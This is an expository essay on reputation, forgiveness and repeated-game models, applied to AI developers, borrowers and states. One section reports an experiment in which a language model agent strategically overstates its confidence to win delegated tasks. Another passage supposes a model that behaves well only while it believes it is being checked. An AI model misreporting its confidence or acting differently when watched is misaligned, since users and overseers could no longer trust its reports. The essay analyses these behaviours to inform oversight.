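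The 1989 result describes how much a patient player earns but doesn't settle how often it behaves like the committed type. Li and Pei (2020) study that frequency separately in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games*. So even a developer with much to gain from a good reputation may not keep every promise.

### Noisy signs and reputations that wear out

Customers seldom see directly whether a company kept its promise. They may see a late report or a strange test result, but either could have an innocent cause. Game theorists call this *imperfect monitoring*. Suppose a committed developer produces a bad sign in 5% of quarters, and an opportunist that cuts corners does so in 20% of quarters. The opportunist is four times as likely to produce a bad sign in a given quarter, so an observer who was 90% sure that a developer is committed should be 69% sure after one bad sign and 36% sure after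 two.

If a committed developer produces a bad sign in 5% of quarters, it has a 40% chance of producing at least one in ten quarters, so an observer who treated one bad sign as proof of opportunism would condemn many committed developers. But if the 5% is only a guess and the true rate is 1%, the first bad sign should lower the observer's belief that the developer is committed from 90% to 31%.

Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) showed that a patient player can still gain from a reputation when observations are noisy. The main condition is that different behavior produces different patterns of outcomes in the long run. An opportunist that imitates the committed type will sometimes be unlucky, but it produces bad signs at the committed type's rate of 5%, so their records eventually look alike.

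However, *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) showed that under imperfect monitoring no opportunist can permanently sustain a reputation for behaviour it would abandon if everyone knew its type. When observers are almost certain that a developer is committed, a bad sign barely changes their belief. In the example above, a belief of 99.9% falls only to 99.6%. An opportunist can then cut corners with almost no immediate damage to its reputation. But cutting corners raises its rate of bad signs to 20%, and in the long run the observers notice. The odds of commitment typically halve about every five quarters, so an observer who was 90% sure falls to roughly 50% after about 16 quarters.

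The 1992 result still holds, because a patient player can profit from its reputation for a very long time before losing it. But an observer should be careful about excusing a bad sign because of the good years before it. Those years make an accident more plausible, but they also let an opportunist relax with little damage to its reputation.

### When the fear of looking bad causes harm

A reputation can also lead a well-meaning player to behave badly. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe a mechanic who alone can tell whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest one wants to do the right repair, but each engine replacement makes customers more suspicious. When one more replacement would drive customers away, the honest mechanic does a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine. Customers foresee this and stop coming,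 and the same problem then arises for mechanics with better reputations. If the mechanic is very patient, nearly all the value of the business disappears.

Safety measures can put AI developers in the mechanic's position. Withdrawing a faulty model is often the responsible choice, but it also shows that the developer released one. If customers treat every withdrawal as a sign of carelessness, even a careful company has a reason to keep a faulty model in service. Withdrawals then become rarer and less informative about which companies are careful. Unlike the mechanic's customers, outsiders can sometimes check whether a withdrawal was needed, and the problem is smaller if they do.

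### When the type can change

Phelan (2006), in *Public Trust and Government Betrayal*, considers citizens who don't know whether their government will seize what they invest. A trustworthy government never does, while an opportunistic one sometimes does. Occasionally one type replaces the other without the citizens seeing it. A seizure proves that the government was opportunistic at the time, but a trustworthy one may have replaced it since. Trust therefore returns gradually as years pass without another seizure.

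The same arithmetic works for a developer. Suppose that each year an opportunistic management has a 10% chance of being replaced by a committed one, and a committed management has a 5% chance of being replaced by an opportunistic one. Suppose also that opportunistic managements commit a breach in half of all years and committed ones never do. After a breach, the probability that the developer is committed at the start of the next year is 10%. One clean year raises it to 25%, two to 44%, three to 62% and five to 83%. It never goes above 91%, because the management may have changed recently.

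If types could not change, the probability would have stayed at zero. Replacement lets a developer regain trust after a breach, but it also limits how much anyone should rely on a record built by people who may have left. In Phelan's model, the opportunist chooses how often to seize property. This example instead fixes the opportunist's breach rate at one half, so the exact speed of recovery is only illustrative.

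### When every type is tempted

Every model so far has included a type that never gives in to temptation, which is hard to believe of a company with investors and competitors. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) has no such type. In its model, a seller meets a long series of buyers, each of whom decides whether to trust it. When a buyer trusts it, the seller earns 1 by delivering poor quality and 1−θ by delivering good quality, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is the amount the seller gives up by being honest. Sellers differ only in θ, which buyers can't see, and all of them would gain by cheating.

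A buyer gains b from good quality and loses c from poor quality, so trusting a seller makes sense if the chance of good quality is at least c/(b+c). If the loss is three times the gain, the chance has to be at least 75%. In the equilibria that are best for sellers, even the seller with the lowest cost of honesty cheats repeatedly, so cheating doesn't necessarily show that a seller has a higher cost.

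Suppose buyers think a seller is equally likely to have a low or a high cost of honesty. Under Pei's rule for updating beliefs, with one choice of constants, the low-cost seller delivers good quality with probability 75.75% and the high-cost seller with probability 74.25%. Bad quality lowers the probability that the seller has a low cost from 50% to only 48.5%, and good quality raises it to 50.5%. This slow learning benefits the seller, who can cheat and then rebuild its reputation.

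If the seller cheats too often, it reaches a stage at which a low-cost seller would deliver good quality for certain, so one more betrayal would prove that the seller's cost is high. A betrayal can therefore move the buyers' belief by only a point and a half at one time and make them certain at another, even if the two betrayals look identical.

When no type is immune, buyers learn little about the seller from a betrayal early in the game, because they already expected about one delivery in four to be poor. In the terms used earlier, the sellers have similar breach rates around a high average, so the forecast risk of a breach stays high whether or not one has just occurred.

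Pei notes that reputations in online markets behave roughly this way. Earlier studies found that one recent bad rating has no significant effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones. But his model also has equilibria in which buyers never trust anyone, and it can't predict which equilibrium a real market will reach. A developer that excused its breach by saying that every company does the same would still have to show that it broke its commitments no more often than the others did.

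### An AI agent with a reputation to manage

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a language model agent that reports how confident it is about a task before a user decides whether to delegate it. The agent earns a fee for every task it gets, even if it fails. It may be honest or strategic and may have high or low ability, and the user sees a result only if she delegates the task. A failure therefore leaves her unsure whether the agent exaggerated its confidence and whether it has high ability.

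They prove that in a two-round version of the game, strategic agents will not report honestly in equilibrium. If users thought that even strategic agents told the truth, they would attribute a failure to bad luck, and an agent could exaggerate without risk. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. A user who is 80% sure that an agent is honest sees it report high confidence and then fail. She should stay at 80% if she believes that strategic agents report truthfully, but drop to 33% if she believes that they always report high confidence. The likelihood ratio of the failure therefore depends on how she thinks a strategic agent would have reported.

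Users are also more willing to attribute a failure to bad luck when they already trust the agent. If users delegate only after a confident report, the model predicts that a strategic agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure will claim high confidence on every task. This is the same problem that erodes reputations, but it arises here within a single exchange.

In the experiment, a language model was given its true chance of success on each task, so that ignorance could not explain a false report. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicted it always would. Users were certain to delegate after a confident report, but the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. In a further test with mathematics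 questions, the model had to judge its own chance of success. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points within it.

A user who knows about the exaggeration can discount the reports, but this recovers only part of her loss. Arghal and colleagues calculate that 71% of the loss comes from information the reports no longer contain. The experiment shows that a language model can trade a present gain against its future reputation when the task sets up that choice. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers put the model in the role of an agent that earns fees.

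### Developers, models and new versions

An AI developer fits the reputation models fairly well. It expects to deal with customers and regulators for years, and they can see much of what it has done, so it has a reason to imitate a committed company. It should breach mostly when keeping a promise would require a large sacrifice or when it expects few further dealings with either group. But its leaders and investors change, so Phelan's model, in which the type can change, probably fits better than one with a permanent type. Both breaches and good conduct under a previous chief executive should therefore count for less.

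A developer also knows more than its customers about how dangerous its products are. *Reputation Effects Under Interdependent Values* (2023) studies cases in which a player's private knowledge matters directly to the others. When committed types are rare, building a reputation can bring so little that the player has a definite reason to abandon it. In that case, even a company that customers thought well of could breach a commitment deliberately.

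Reputation models fit an AI model less well. A released version usually retains little from one customer's conversation to the next, and it loses nothing when a customer leaves unless training has given it a goal that depends on people using it. It therefore resembles the firm in Milgrom and Roberts's game that follows a simple rule. Its breach is evidence about the rule and the conditions that trigger it, and observers can go back to estimating a breach rate. However, a model with aims that extend beyond one conversation might behave well while it expected its developer to be checking. A clean test record would then be as uninformative as the monopolist's early price wars.

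A new version of an AI model may be a new type, although it shares a developer and often much of its training with the old one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it inherits its predecessor's tendency, harmful or not, and that otherwise it has the 10% chance of a harmful tendency that observers would give any new model. If a breach has left observers 90% sure that the old version had a harmful tendency, they should start at 58% for the new one. A good record also carries over only in part. If observers put the chance at 1% for the old version, they should start at 4.6% for the new one.

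## When should a deviation be forgiven in a repeated game?

In the reputation models, customers leave a company after a breach because they think worse of it. But players can have reason to punish a deviation even when nobody has a hidden type. Economists usually study this with the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing each other's choice. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Two rival developers face a similar choice if they have agreed to finish their safety tests before every launch. Each would gain by skipping the tests, whatever the other did, but both would be better off if they both kept the agreement than if they both ignored it.

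If the game lasts one round, both players defect. If it continues indefinitely, both can cooperate by playing *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Whether this works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a point earned in the next round. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1−δ) in total. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. No punishment in this game is harsher than permanent defection, so players with a lower δ can't sustain full cooperation under any rule.

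Such a harsh rule works badly once players make mistakes. Suppose each player has a 5% chance of defecting by accident in every round. The chance that at least one of them defects in a given round is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the first accident comes after about ten rounds on average and ends cooperation for good. Two players who both wanted to cooperate for a hundred rounds would spend about ninety of them punishing each other.

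*Tit-for-tat*, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, looks more forgiving. A player using it starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that one mistake can leave two such players taking turns defecting, because the victim defects in reply just as the offender returns to cooperation. Each then earns an average of 2.5 points a round. Another accident may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. In the long run, the four possible outcomes of a round are equally common and each player averages 2.25 points, the same as if both moved at random. Making accidents rarer doesn't raise this average, because feuds then last longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically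 at arbitrarily low noise levels".

### Rules that survive an accident

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. A player using *generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and also cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If q is too high, defecting becomes profitable. Someone who defects once against this strategy gains 2 points. If they then return to cooperation, they face retaliation with probability 1−q, which costs them 3 points. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if 3(1−q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. Someone who defects in every round averages 1 + 4q points, which is more than 3 only if q is above 1/2. The general formula takes the lower of these two limits:

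q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Here a lone defector gets T = 5 points and the victim gets S = 0, while each player gets R = 3 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, the player can forgive one defection in three. If both players do this and each has a 5% accident rate, they average 2.86 points a round, compared with 2.25 under tit-for-tat.

The formula assumes that accidents are rare and players are very patient. At a 5% accident rate, the safe limit falls to about 29%. If accidents are rare but the discount factor is 0.9, the limit is 26%. Below a discount factor of 2/3, this strategy can't safely forgive anything. An impatient developer, such as one short of cash, is therefore riskier to forgive.

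The right amount of generosity also depends on the other players' strategies. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and generous tit-for-tat eventually won. But according to the science magazine Discover, it could win only because harsher strategies had cleared the way. A population can also become too generous. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes how players who always cooperate can gradually replace tit-for-tat players by chance, after which players who always defect can invade.

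An offender can also stop a feud by accepting the punishment. Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, a player who defects by accident cooperates in the next round while the victim retaliates, and then both resume cooperation. The offender earns 5 and then 0, and the victim 0 and then 5, so each gets only one point less than from two rounds of cooperation. This works only if they agree about what happened. If one player mistakes cooperation for defection and retaliates, the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked and strikes back. Similarly, a developer that admits a breach and accepts an outside audit can end the matter, but one that believes the accusation is false has no reason to be contrite.

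The victim of a defection can also be the first to offer cooperation again. Zagorsky (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a noisy game in which the players take turns. The most common strategy in the cooperative alliance that emerged was Forgiver. A player using it retaliates once and then offers cooperation again, even if the other player has defected a second time.

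Under all these rules, players respond to individual moves. The economist Roy Radner instead proposed *review strategies*, in which a player judges a whole block of rounds and punishes only if the total is worse than bad luck would plausibly explain. In the earlier example, a committed developer produces a bad sign in 5% of periods and an opportunist does so in 20%. If customers punish every bad sign, they punish the committed developer in one period out of twenty. If they review 40 periods together and punish only after six or more bad signs, the committed developer fails 1.4% of reviews and the opportunist fails 84%.

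The longer review block makes the judgment more accurate but delays the punishment, so it deters only a patient player. It also lets a developer with a clean first half cut corners in the second. Forty quarters is ten years, which is too long to wait to judge an AI company. Reviews suit an AI model better than a company, since evaluators can run 40 trials of a model in an afternoon.

### Punishment without suspicion

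So far, forgiving an accident has looked like the sensible thing to do whenever the players can afford it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed why players might have to punish even when they are certain that nobody cheated. Their model is about a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that they can charge more. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but it also falls when demand happens to be weak, which the firms can't observe directly. The agreement works as follows:

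1. The firms choose a trigger price and restrict their output for as long as the market price stays at or above it.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
3. They then resume the restricted output, and nobody has to prove its innocence.
4. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more at once but makes a price war more likely. The firms set the terms so that the expected loss from a small increase in output cancels the gain.

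No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it, so they attribute a low price to weak demand, not cheating. They start the price war anyway, because if they excused a low price whenever they were sure that no one had cheated, they would always excuse it, and overproducing would then be profitable. Once the price war begins, no firm can gain by staying out, because it would lose money by holding back output while the others compete.

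Bayes' rule allows an observer to punish a breach without thinking worse of whoever committed it. An observer who assigns cheating zero probability before a bad sign will still do so afterwards, whatever the likelihood ratio. The observer punishes anyway because punishment is part of a policy that keeps that probability at zero. Similarly, customers could impose a penalty agreed in advance on a developer whose safety report was late, even if they were certain the delay was an accident.

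This kind of deterrence can lead to a lot of punishment even when nobody cheats. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are averages, so that nobody can infer the other player's move from one round's earnings. Both players see only a public sign, which is bad in 5% of rounds if both cooperate and in 20% if one defects. With a discount factor of 0.95, each bad sign must lead to 15 rounds of mutual defection to make cheating unprofitable. Two players who never cheat would then spend about 43% of their time punishing each other. Better monitoring would reduce this. If the sign were bad in 50% of the rounds in which someone defected, three rounds of punishment would be enough, and the players would spend only 13% of their time on it.

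Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s fitted their model quite well. Estimates for the rail freight cartel imply a price war about once a year, lasting around ten weeks. In the model, these price wars help hold the cartel together, whereas other economists had read such episodes as signs that a cartel was breaking down. Likewise, occasional penalties under an AI safety agreement would not show that the agreement was failing.

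The model doesn't fully fit AI developers. The cartel can't single out a suspect, so every firm suffers in a price war, whereas customers and regulators can usually penalise one developer. Also, when the price drops, all the firms would be better off agreeing to skip the price war, and if they expect to do so, the threat of one no longer deters anyone. Customers who depend on a developer's product would be similarly tempted to waive a penalty. They could resist by writing the penalty into a contract or giving the decision to a regulator that doesn't use the product.

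### Reputations that inform and reputations that deter

In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2007) distinguish two uses of reputation. A *signalling* reputation helps customers learn how good a service is. Their example is a web service that handles every request with the same program, so one customer's bad experience is evidence about what the next will get. A *sanctioning* reputation gives a provider a reason to make an effort each time. Their example is a barber who can give a good shave but may do a sloppy job to save time unless he would lose future business.

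A released AI model is more like the web service, because a penalty doesn't change it, but the company is more like the barber, since it decides how much effort to put into each round of tests. A customer may accept the company's explanation, barely change their forecast, and still impose a penalty because the next company might give the same explanation falsely. If the customer can check the explanation, and the company couldn't have prevented the accident with more care, waiving the penalty does little to weaken deterrence.

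Jurca and Faltings propose a way to reward honesty about failures. The provider first has a chance to admit a failure and refund the client. If it claims that the service was good and the client disagrees, the provider suffers a damaging report and the client pays a small fine. In one equilibrium, the provider always makes an effort and admits its accidents, because an unhappy client would leave. In other equilibria, clients tolerate some cheating because the alternatives are poor. Customers with only a few capable AI developers to choose from could easily end up tolerating cheating for the same reason.

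### How people treat a first defection

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people respond when they can't tell an accident from a betrayal. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

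A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. When the partner gained only 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time. In the other three treatments, where cooperation could be part of an equilibrium, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

The experiment measured *leniency* (continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection) separately from *forgiveness* (returning to cooperation after punishing). In those three treatments, players were lenient in 63% to 67% of the relevant cases and forgiving in 18% to 33%. When there were no accidents and the gain was largest, they were lenient in 42% and forgiving in 19%. Many players wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time.

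Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated what each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies that people actually used.

| Strategy | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 4 | Partner gains 5 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (punish only two defections in a row) | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
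| Lenient grim (defect forever after three bad rounds in a row) | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

When the gain from cooperation was largest, tit-for-two-tats earned more than any other strategy that people used, and grim trigger earned 19% less. When the gain was smallest, constant defection earned the most, and tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much. Leniency was a good policy where cooperation was valuable and enough of the other players wanted to cooperate.

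Tit-for-two-tats was also open to exploitation, because a player who defects every other round never triggers its punishment. When the gain from cooperation was largest, defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73, slightly more than any strategy in the table, but hardly anyone tried it. These players earned about $22 each for a 90-minute session. I expect a company with billions at stake, or an AI agent trained to maximise its score, would look harder for ways to exploit leniency.

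FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful. But in the experiment, every defection did the same modest damage and either player could recover in the next round.

### A race with voluntary safety commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a setting closer to AI, in which two developers race to finish a product. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The winner takes a large prize, or they split it if they tie. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

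If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two developers together do better by skipping them as long as the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Above that they would both be better off safe, but competition still favours skipping until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, commitments could therefore help. Before the race, each developer may offer to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both agree. There are five strategies:

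- A *loyal* developer commits and keeps its word, but never punishes a partner that cheats. It skips precautions if the partner won't commit.
- A *punisher* behaves in the same way, except that it also punishes a partner that cheats.
- A *cheat* commits and skips precautions anyway.
- An *open risk-taker* refuses to commit and skips precautions.
- An *independent safe developer* refuses to commit but always takes precautions.

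Punishment slows the cheat and may also slow the punisher. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty. Han and colleagues found that open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and independent safe developers when the risk is high. Commitments reduced unsafe conduct most clearly when the risk was in the middle range and punishing a cheat also slowed the punisher considerably. Commitments work partly because punishers skip precautions against anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage over a punisher. Some cheats survived where punishment was inefficient.

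The rule used for comparison punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had promised anything. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, that rule also suppressed risk-taking when the risk was low, where the model treats risk-taking as beneficial. But the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. Two companies that can lose only their own earnings may accept a one-in-three chance of disaster, but the public would hardly accept it if the disaster could harm other people.

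This model has no accidental breaches either. A cheat skips precautions in every round and a loyal developer never does, so a single breach identifies a cheat with certainty. The results support having penalties ready for broken commitments, but they don't show how to treat a developer that misses one deadline by mistake.

### Where forgiveness fails

Every rule for forgiving a deviation depends on later rounds in which the players can still respond, and there may be none if one deviation can win the race. Suppose a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 3 points a round by keeping its commitments, for a discounted total of 30. If it defects and its rivals punish it forever, it gets 5 points now and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14. But suppose defecting might instead put it permanently ahead, which would be worth 100. Defecting is then the better choice if the chance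 of winning is above about 19%, even though the punishment for failing is as harsh as the game allows. A more forgiving rule would make defecting attractive at an even lower chance of winning.

In the main calculations by Han and colleagues, the prize is 10,000, while the whole market earns 400 during an average race, so losing some of that income would barely deter anyone. Their penalty works by slowing the cheat before it finishes the race. A real penalty for breaking a safety commitment would also have to take effect before the launch that the breach was meant to speed up, or be large enough to cancel the gain from that launch.

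Leniency also fails if the first deviation does irreversible harm. Tit-for-two-tats lets every player defect once without retaliation, which is tolerable if a defection loses the other player a few points but not if it could release a dangerous pathogen design. The number of unpunished defections also depends on who counts as a player. If an operator runs ten thousand copies of one model and gives each a second chance, the model can defect ten thousand times without punishment. It makes more sense to treat all the copies as one player with one record. Similarly, if customers don't share information, a developer can defect once against each of them without punishment.

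Forgiving a player doesn't require restoring the conditions that made the breach possible. If an agent accidentally deletes a hospital's records, the hospital may reasonably decide not to penalise the developer and still never again give an agent permission to delete records.

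## What does a first violation predict among states, borrowers and firms?

Countries that have defaulted on their debts tend to default again, and the pattern is similar for companies that break the law and factory workers who have accidents. A first violation may make a second more likely, or it may only reveal that the violator was already more prone to violations.

### Different from the start, or changed by the event

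Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, studied this problem with accident records from munitions factories. One table covers nearly 650 women who worked on six-inch explosive shells for five weeks. If they had all faced the same constant risk, their accidents would have followed the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events. Greenwood and Yule compared the Poisson model with one in which risk varied from woman to woman but didn't change after an accident.

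| Accidents in five weeks | Women observed | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risks differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The second model fits much better. It implies that a woman who had one accident should expect 0.64 accidents in the next five weeks, compared with 0.31 for a woman who had none.

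However, a quite different model produces exactly the same expected numbers. In this model, every woman starts with the same risk, 0.38 accidents per five weeks, and each accident adds 0.40 to her risk, perhaps because it injures or unnerves her. A woman who has had one accident can again expect twice as many as a woman who has had none, so a single set of counts can't show which model is right, but counts from the next five weeks could. The group's average should stay at 0.47 accidents if the women differed from the start, and rise to 0.69 if accidents cause more accidents.

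An accident can also make a person more careful. Greenwood and Yule estimated that a worker's risk in a shrapnel-shell workshop fell from 0.60 to 0.50 after the first accident, although their model fitted the workshop's records poorly.

Economists call the first explanation *heterogeneity* (lasting differences between people) and the second *state dependence* (the event itself changes what happens later). Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, illustrates them with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event occurs. Under heterogeneity, each person's urn has its own fixed mix of colours, so a red draw is evidence about the mix but doesn't change it. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but each red draw adds more red balls. Heckman also describes an urn in which some of the balls are repeatedly replaced at random, whatever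 the person draws, so old draws become steadily less informative.

To tell whether an event changes people's later conduct or only reflects lasting differences between them, researchers need each person's history over time, as Bates and Neyman showed in 1951. They can then compare each person's conduct before and after the event. If they pool everyone and ignore the lasting differences, they will attribute those differences to the event. Heckman found this problem in data on married women's employment. Past work did make later work more likely among women past their childbearing years, but methods that accounted poorly for differences between the women greatly exaggerated the effect.

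Another approach is to measure the differences directly. *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime* (Mancino, Navarro and Rivers) uses psychological tests of serious young offenders to estimate skills that would otherwise be hidden. The equivalent for a company would be to inspect its staffing and testing procedures before anything goes wrong.

A first breach may reveal that a company's controls were already weak, or it may weaken them. Both explanations raise the expected number of later violations, so a forecaster may not care which is right, but a regulator has to. If the company broke its commitment because its controls had always been weak, punishing it without changing them will achieve little. If the breach weakened the controls, for example because the safety staff resigned over it, preventing that breach would have prevented some of the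 later ones too.

### Borrowers who default in good times and bad

Foreign lenders can do little to force a government to repay, so they depend heavily on its record. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, cover 176 states and former states from 1820 onwards. They count 248 defaults by 107 of them, with at least eight each by Ecuador, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela. In an average year, a borrowing country had a 1.7% chance of defaulting on commercial lenders. For countries that defaulted at least once, the chance was 3%, leaving out 1945 to 1980, when there was little lending. The 3% figure includes first defaults, so it isn't a forecast of what follows one.

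Researchers disagree even about how many defaults occurred. Tomz and Wright count one continuous Mexican default from 1982 to 1990, whereas others count four, five or 23 defaults in the same decade. The same record can therefore look like a single failure or a habit, depending on whether an observer counts each missed payment separately.

Lenders also consider the economic conditions in which a default happens. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). In his theory, investors try to distinguish three types of borrower. *Stalwarts* pay in good times and bad, *fair-weather* borrowers pay only in good times, and *lemons* may default even in good times. A government's reputation changes when it acts against investors' expectations. A default in a severe slump therefore does less damage than one in a boom, and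 a government that keeps paying through a slump can improve its reputation.

For illustration, suppose that 40% of borrowers are stalwarts, 40% are fair-weather borrowers and 20% are lemons. Their respective chances of default are 1%, 2% and 30% in a good year, and 5%, 40% and 60% in a bad year.

| What the lender has seen | Chance that the borrower is a lemon | Forecast for a good year | Forecast for a bad year |
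|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 7% | 30% |
| Default in a bad year | 40% | 13% | 46% |
| Default in a good year | 83% | 25% | 55% |
| Payment in a good year | 15% | 6% | 28% |
| Payment in a bad year | 11% | 5% | 23% |

The default in a bad year looks much more excusable if the next year is expected to be good. If the slump continues, the lender should expect a default nearly half the time, almost as often as from a borrower that defaulted in a boom. Bad conditions help excuse a borrower's default only to the extent that they are unlikely to return.

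Lenders may even have tacitly agreed in advance that a borrower can pay less after a disaster. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck call such a default *excusable* and distinguish it from repudiation, in which a government simply refuses to pay. They start by observing that defaults go with identifiably bad conditions, are usually partial, and usually don't stop a country from borrowing again soon afterwards. On this view, an excusable default isn't really a broken promise, because both sides understood that the promise had an exception.

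Hard times only partly explain why countries default. *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?* (Tomz and Wright, 2007) used records from 1820 to 2004 and found that defaults were somewhat more common when output was low. But many countries kept paying through severe shocks, and some defaulted when their economies were doing well. If a government says a recession made payment impossible, a lender can therefore ask how many other governments paid through similar recessions.

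How long a country takes to borrow again after a default depends on the period and the measure. Of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, Tomz found that only Greece managed to borrow while still in default, and it needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia. For the period since the 1970s, one study in the 2013 survey puts the average wait at 4.7 years, falling to 2.9 years more recently. Another, stricter study counts a country as having returned only once it receives a substantial net inflow of money, and finds that half of defaulting countries still haven't returned seven years after the default ends. It also finds that countries with an excusable default return sooner. None of these figures measures lenders' distrust alone, since a country may borrow less because it wants less credit.

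Countries with a history of default pay higher interest. Fourakis (2022) asks whether default ruins a country's reputation or whether a terrible reputation leads to default by making it very expensive to refinance old loans. Either could explain the higher interest. If lenders respond to a first default by charging more, they may help cause the second, even if the government is as willing to pay as before. The higher rate may still be justified, but the second default is then poor evidence that the lenders judged the government's character correctly.

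### Treaties that ask for little

Governments that break treaties often say they misunderstood them or were unable to comply. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that these explanations are often true. They think states generally intend to keep their treaties, and they trace most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative or technical capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. So they recommend clarifying the rules and helping states comply instead of punishing them.

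These innocent causes don't all lead to the same forecast. A dispute over wording should end once the parties agree on what the words mean. But a government that can't inspect its own factories will probably violate the treaty again next year, even if it is sincere. For forecasting purposes, its incapacity is a lasting tendency, although it calls for technical help rather than distrust of its motives.

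George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states comply with most treaties, but argue that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, so complying is easy. The important factor is a treaty's *depth*, which is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties create stronger temptations to cheat, so they need enforcement to work.

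If this is right, a perfect record under shallow treaties is weak evidence of how a state will behave under a deep one, because reliable and unreliable states would both have complied. The two accounts are hard to test against each other, since states choose which treaties to join and may avoid those they expect to break. But they probably apply to different cases, as ambiguity and incapacity are much more plausible explanations for a missed filing deadline than for a secret weapons programme.

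A violation may also be weak evidence about a state's other agreements. George Downs and Michael Jones, in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), argue that a state has several reputations. When it breaks an agreement, others should revise their expectations mainly for agreements that it values no more than the broken one and whose costs rise and fall for similar reasons. For example, a government that abandons a fishing quota because fuel prices have ruined its fleet may well abandon another fishing quota, but its military allies have little new reason to doubt its commitments to them.

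In 1983, American satellites discovered a Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk, a location where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow that type of radar. The Soviet government claimed that the station was for tracking objects in space, and it admitted the violation only in 1989. Yet in 1987, the two countries signed a new treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors from each side visiting the other's sites. The United States was willing to make another agreement because it could check this one more closely, not because it had decided that the radar was an innocent mistake.

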